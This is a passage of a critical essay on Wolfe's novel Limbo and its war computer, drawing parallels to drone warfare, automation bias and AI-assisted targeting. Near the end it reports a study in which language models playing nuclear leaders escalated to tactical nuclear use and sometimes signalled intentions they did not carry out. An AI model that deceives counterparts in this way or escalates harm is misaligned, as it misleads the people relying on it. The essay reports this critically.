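A warning can also describe something that is already wrong, as when a doctor tells a patient about high blood pressure. Wolfe says his subject is "the overtone and undertow of now", and that he chose 1990 because the implications of a year like 1950 would take decades to draw out. On this reading, the war computer exaggerates a habit he saw around him of obeying a large system's output and blaming the system afterwards. The warning holds if people had that habit in 1950 and still have it.

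Brians makes a similar allowance for *Fail-Safe* (1962), Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel about an accidental attack on Moscow. Critics could answer its claims about defence equipment one by one, he writes, but such books work mainly as metaphor. The metaphor in *Limbo* is unusual because EMSIAC stops, and eighteen years later people start another war without it. Brians describes several stories of the 1950s in which weapons keep fighting after their owners have gone, beginning with Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter", published in the same year as *Limbo*. In Mordecai Roshwald's *Level 7* (1959), one side starts a nuclear war by accident and the other side's machines continue it automatically. Readers of those stories learn to fear a machine that nobody can stop.

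### What the first reviewers noticed

The early reviews suggest that few readers took *Limbo* as a warning about computers. *Kirkus Reviews* gave it a star on publication in December 1952 and praised its "prophetic overtones", by which the reviewer meant the self-destructive tendencies of modern civilisation. The review mentions the rare metal, the artificial limbs and the brain surgery, but no computer, and says only that Martine flees America's "constant wars".

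Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, reviewed the novel in February 1953, in a column that the magazine's index, *Stories (by date)*, lists as "Recommended Reading". They called the book a "pretentious hodgepodge" and complained that Wolfe never developed its central idea with convincing details, though they found the idea symbolically interesting. P. Schuyler Miller, in *Astounding* in January 1954, admired a "colossus of a novel" but disliked its "endless talk". The three reviewers' best-known complaints are about how Wolfe wrote the book, and none is specifically about the war computer.

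The British reviewer came closest to addressing automated war, in The Spectator's *Such People in It* (1953). He names Wiener as one of Wolfe's two main sources and credits Wiener with seeing a second industrial revolution in "the electronic calculator and the robot factory". He also lists "electronic brains" among the marvels that a modern hero must stand above. Yet he never says that such a brain directs the novel's war, and he admires Martine, the angry man who shouts "NO!".

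The neglect is understandable, since EMSIAC is out of action for nearly the whole story and the society of voluntary amputees draws so much attention. Later publishers have put more emphasis on the computer. The synopsis that the bookseller Blackwell's prints for a more recent edition mentions in its first few lines that the superpowers "waged computer-driven atomic war". Readers who already worry about computers in war can find that worry in *Limbo* more easily than readers could in 1952.

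### Wolfe's later statements

Wolfe returned to science fiction in 1972 with two stories for Harlan Ellison's anthology *Again, Dangerous Visions*. One of them, "The Bisquit Position", attacks the Vietnam War and centres on a dog burned by napalm. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Wolfe's afterword to the two stories expressed extreme hostility to science, and to science fiction as its handmaiden.

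Wolfe's afterword sounds as if he would have wanted *Limbo* read as a warning against machines, but that reading fits the novel badly. Martine decides that blaming the machine is an excuse, and a general attack on science comes close to the same excuse. Wolfe wrote the afterword twenty years after the novel, with a war in between, so it is better evidence of what he thought in 1972 than of what he meant in 1952.

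The claim that Wolfe wrote *Limbo* as a parody of science fiction is no better supported. Miller repeated it only as a rumour when he reviewed Ellison's anthology in *Analog* in April 1973, and called the novel an "unintended dark-horse classic".

In 1976 Wolfe reviewed Paul Dickson's *The Electronic Battlefield*, a book about the automation of real war, for *Books West Magazine*. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book covers electronic sensors that detect people, laser guidance, small bomblets and pilotless aircraft. It also covers a 1966 proposal by the Jason group, scientists who advised the Pentagon, to cut enemy supply lines with an electronic "fence". The United States built a version of the fence in Laos. Sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail radioed signals to computers in Thailand, where analysts used the results to direct aircraft. Field reports went in and orders to bombers came out,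 much as in the Pentagon's plan in *Self Portrait*, but with people between the computer and the pilot. Wolfe was still following the subject at about sixty, but reviewing this book does not make his satire a forecast.

### The drone operator as alibi

Ryder makes the fullest case that the novel applies to present-day war. In *Limbo*, the survivors use the machine as a scapegoat. Ryder argues that drone warfare reverses this, and that the operator has become the machine's alibi.

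He first argues that a programmed machine can act only on choices that somebody made beforehand. Programming an autonomous weapon requires a "decision about the decision", a phrase he takes from *Drone Theory* (2013) by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. The phrase refers to the choice of one value that fixes all the automatic decisions to come.

A small calculation shows how much such a value can contain. The figures are invented. Suppose that a system gives each person a score p, its estimate of the chance that he is a combatant, and that its owners consider killing a bystander k times as bad as letting a combatant go. By their own reckoning they should strike only when the expected harm of striking is smaller than the expected harm of holding back:

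k(1 − p) < p, which means p > k/(k + 1)

The threshold is 0.9 if k is 9 and 0.8 if k is 4. An official who lowers the setting from 0.9 to 0.8 has therefore decided that a bystander's life counts for less than half as much as before, whether or not he thinks of it that way. If 1,000 people have scores between the two settings, averaging 0.85, the change adds all of them to the list, including about 150 bystanders, without anyone having decided on each person individually.

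Ryder thinks the choice of value is less of a problem than writing an ethical decision into code at all. He relies on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that meeting an obligation to one person means sacrificing one's obligations to everyone else. If so, the machine only exposes a sacrifice that every human choice involves. But because this argument applies equally to every choice, it gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.9 to one of 0.8. Chamayou's version is more useful because it traces the number to a person who picked it.

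Ryder then turns to the Predator and Reaper drones that the United States has used to kill terrorism suspects. He writes that computers do most of the work, including selecting the targets, while commanders keep a human "in the loop" to oversee the process and take responsibility for it. He doubts that the human is free to object. He cites Laurie Calhoun's *We Kill Because We Can* (2015), which argues that the operators' business is to kill and that the agencies behind them become dispensable if they do not. Ryder asks why an operator should ever say no when success is measured in hours flown and targets killed. The operator is useful as an alibi because he might refuse, even if the chance is remote.

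Ryder overstates the automation. A crew on the ground flies a Reaper and releases its weapons, and people choose its targets, often with the help of software. His point about incentives still holds, since a person can be under pressure to approve a strike regardless of who or what proposed it.

The phrase "alibi for the machine" is also misleading, because a machine cannot be punished and so doesn't need an alibi. The alibi benefits the people who bought the system, set its thresholds and wrote the operator's orders. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents in automated systems, calls the person nearest the controls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. Blame passes from people to a computer in *Limbo* and from senior people to a junior one in Ryder's drone war, and in both cases this protects those who decided to build and use the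 system.

### Can a soldier refuse?

Ryder ends with the more sweeping suggestion that there is no such thing as a "human" decision and that perhaps everybody really is a small EMSIAC. He considers another of Chamayou's examples, in which a soldier catches an enemy off guard, smoking a cigarette, and does not fire. Chamayou thinks such a soldier asks himself "What will I become?" and wants to remain a combatant rather than turn into an assassin. Ryder replies that the spared enemy may kill somebody later, and that a robot, free of fear and fatigue, might make the better ethical choice. Armies train soldiers to act like robots, so when a soldier baulks, his "programming" has failed.

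Martine is an awkward case for this view. Ryder first calls him the only character who could be considered properly human, because he refused. He then takes this back because Martine went on to perform lobotomies on his island and so joined another oppressive system. But Martine's refusal was still a choice, even if he chose badly later. If the theory takes every act of obedience as evidence that the programming works, and every refusal as evidence only that it failed, then no conduct could ever count against it, which is also the defect in Bergler's account of masochism.

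Ryder's own evidence suggests the opposite. He cites Alexander Blackman, a British Royal Marine convicted of murder in 2013 for shooting a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan. The conviction was later reduced to manslaughter, and Blackman left prison after three and a half years. Ryder argues that the case shows society wants robotic soldiers and then punishes them for behaving as programmed. But the law forbade Blackman to kill a wounded prisoner, so he was punished for departing from his programming. Ryder also cites a US Army survey in which 45 per cent of soldiers said they would not report a comrade who injured or killed a civilian. These soldiers would be breaking a rule out of loyalty. Soldiers sometimes disobey orders, whether to spare a life or to take one, and the lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Ryder also quotes, says that commanders can never have absolute "compliance confidence"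 in a soldier.

The evidence on how often people depart from a machine's advice is closer to Ryder's fears. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it were more likely to miss the problem than those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

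Students in a laboratory risk nothing, but similar cases have occurred in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado and killed both men on board. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had very little time to decide, trusted the classification.

The best-known contrary case is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. He had no orders to weigh such things, but he drew on an understanding of how a nuclear war would start that the warning system could not represent.

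*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which people's knowledge of AI affected how far they relied on its advice when identifying aircraft. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. Operators can therefore refuse a machine's advice, and armies can make refusal more or less likely through training and through the time and information they give operators.

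### Recommendations instead of orders

The largest difference between EMSIAC and the military AI of 2025 and 2026 is that the real systems mostly recommend actions rather than order them. In 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets, but officers still approve the strikes.

How much a person's approval means depends on how they give it. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported on software that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about twenty seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. One said that on days with too few targets they attacked at a lower threshold, which is an example of Chamayou's "decision about the decision". The Israeli army disputed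 the report, saying the software was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Both halves of Wolfe's satire are recognisable in this dispute. The officers describe following a machine's output with hardly a glance, as the soldiers in *Limbo* follow the tape. The dispute also concerns blame, since the software effectively made the decision by the officers' account, while the analysts made it by the army's.

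Wolfe missed how much harder advice can be to resist than an order. EMSIAC commanded Martine to turn back, and he knew the date on which he refused. An officer who works through a list of recommendations may never reach such a clear point of refusal, because each approval is small, quick and formally his own decision. Wolfe also imagined one central computer on each side. A modern targeting process links sensors, databases and programs from different suppliers, so an error may pass through many people and systems, and no one can stop the process by ripping the cables out of a single machine.

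Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests the older idea of a machine in supreme command by having three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave way or withdrew. Like the EMSIACs, the models played a two-handed game, but with more guile, reasoning about what the opponent believed and sometimes signalling intentions they did not carry out. Nobody dies in such a game, and the results depend on how the designer sets it up, so they are weak evidence about a real crisis. They are still a fair reason not to repeat the mistake of Wolfe's generals, who put a machine in command of the war after seeing it win at chess.

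The Science Diplomat reported in November 2026 that a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after thirteen years of discussion. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. In the same month, Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

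*Limbo* shows why a rule that humans must be "involved" in automated war is too loose. People took part in every stage of EMSIAC's war: they flew the planes, dropped the bombs and repaired the wounded. A rule that required only that a person operate the weapon would have permitted all of it. To exclude EMSIAC, a rule would have to require that somebody with the time, information and authority to refuse decides whether to attack.
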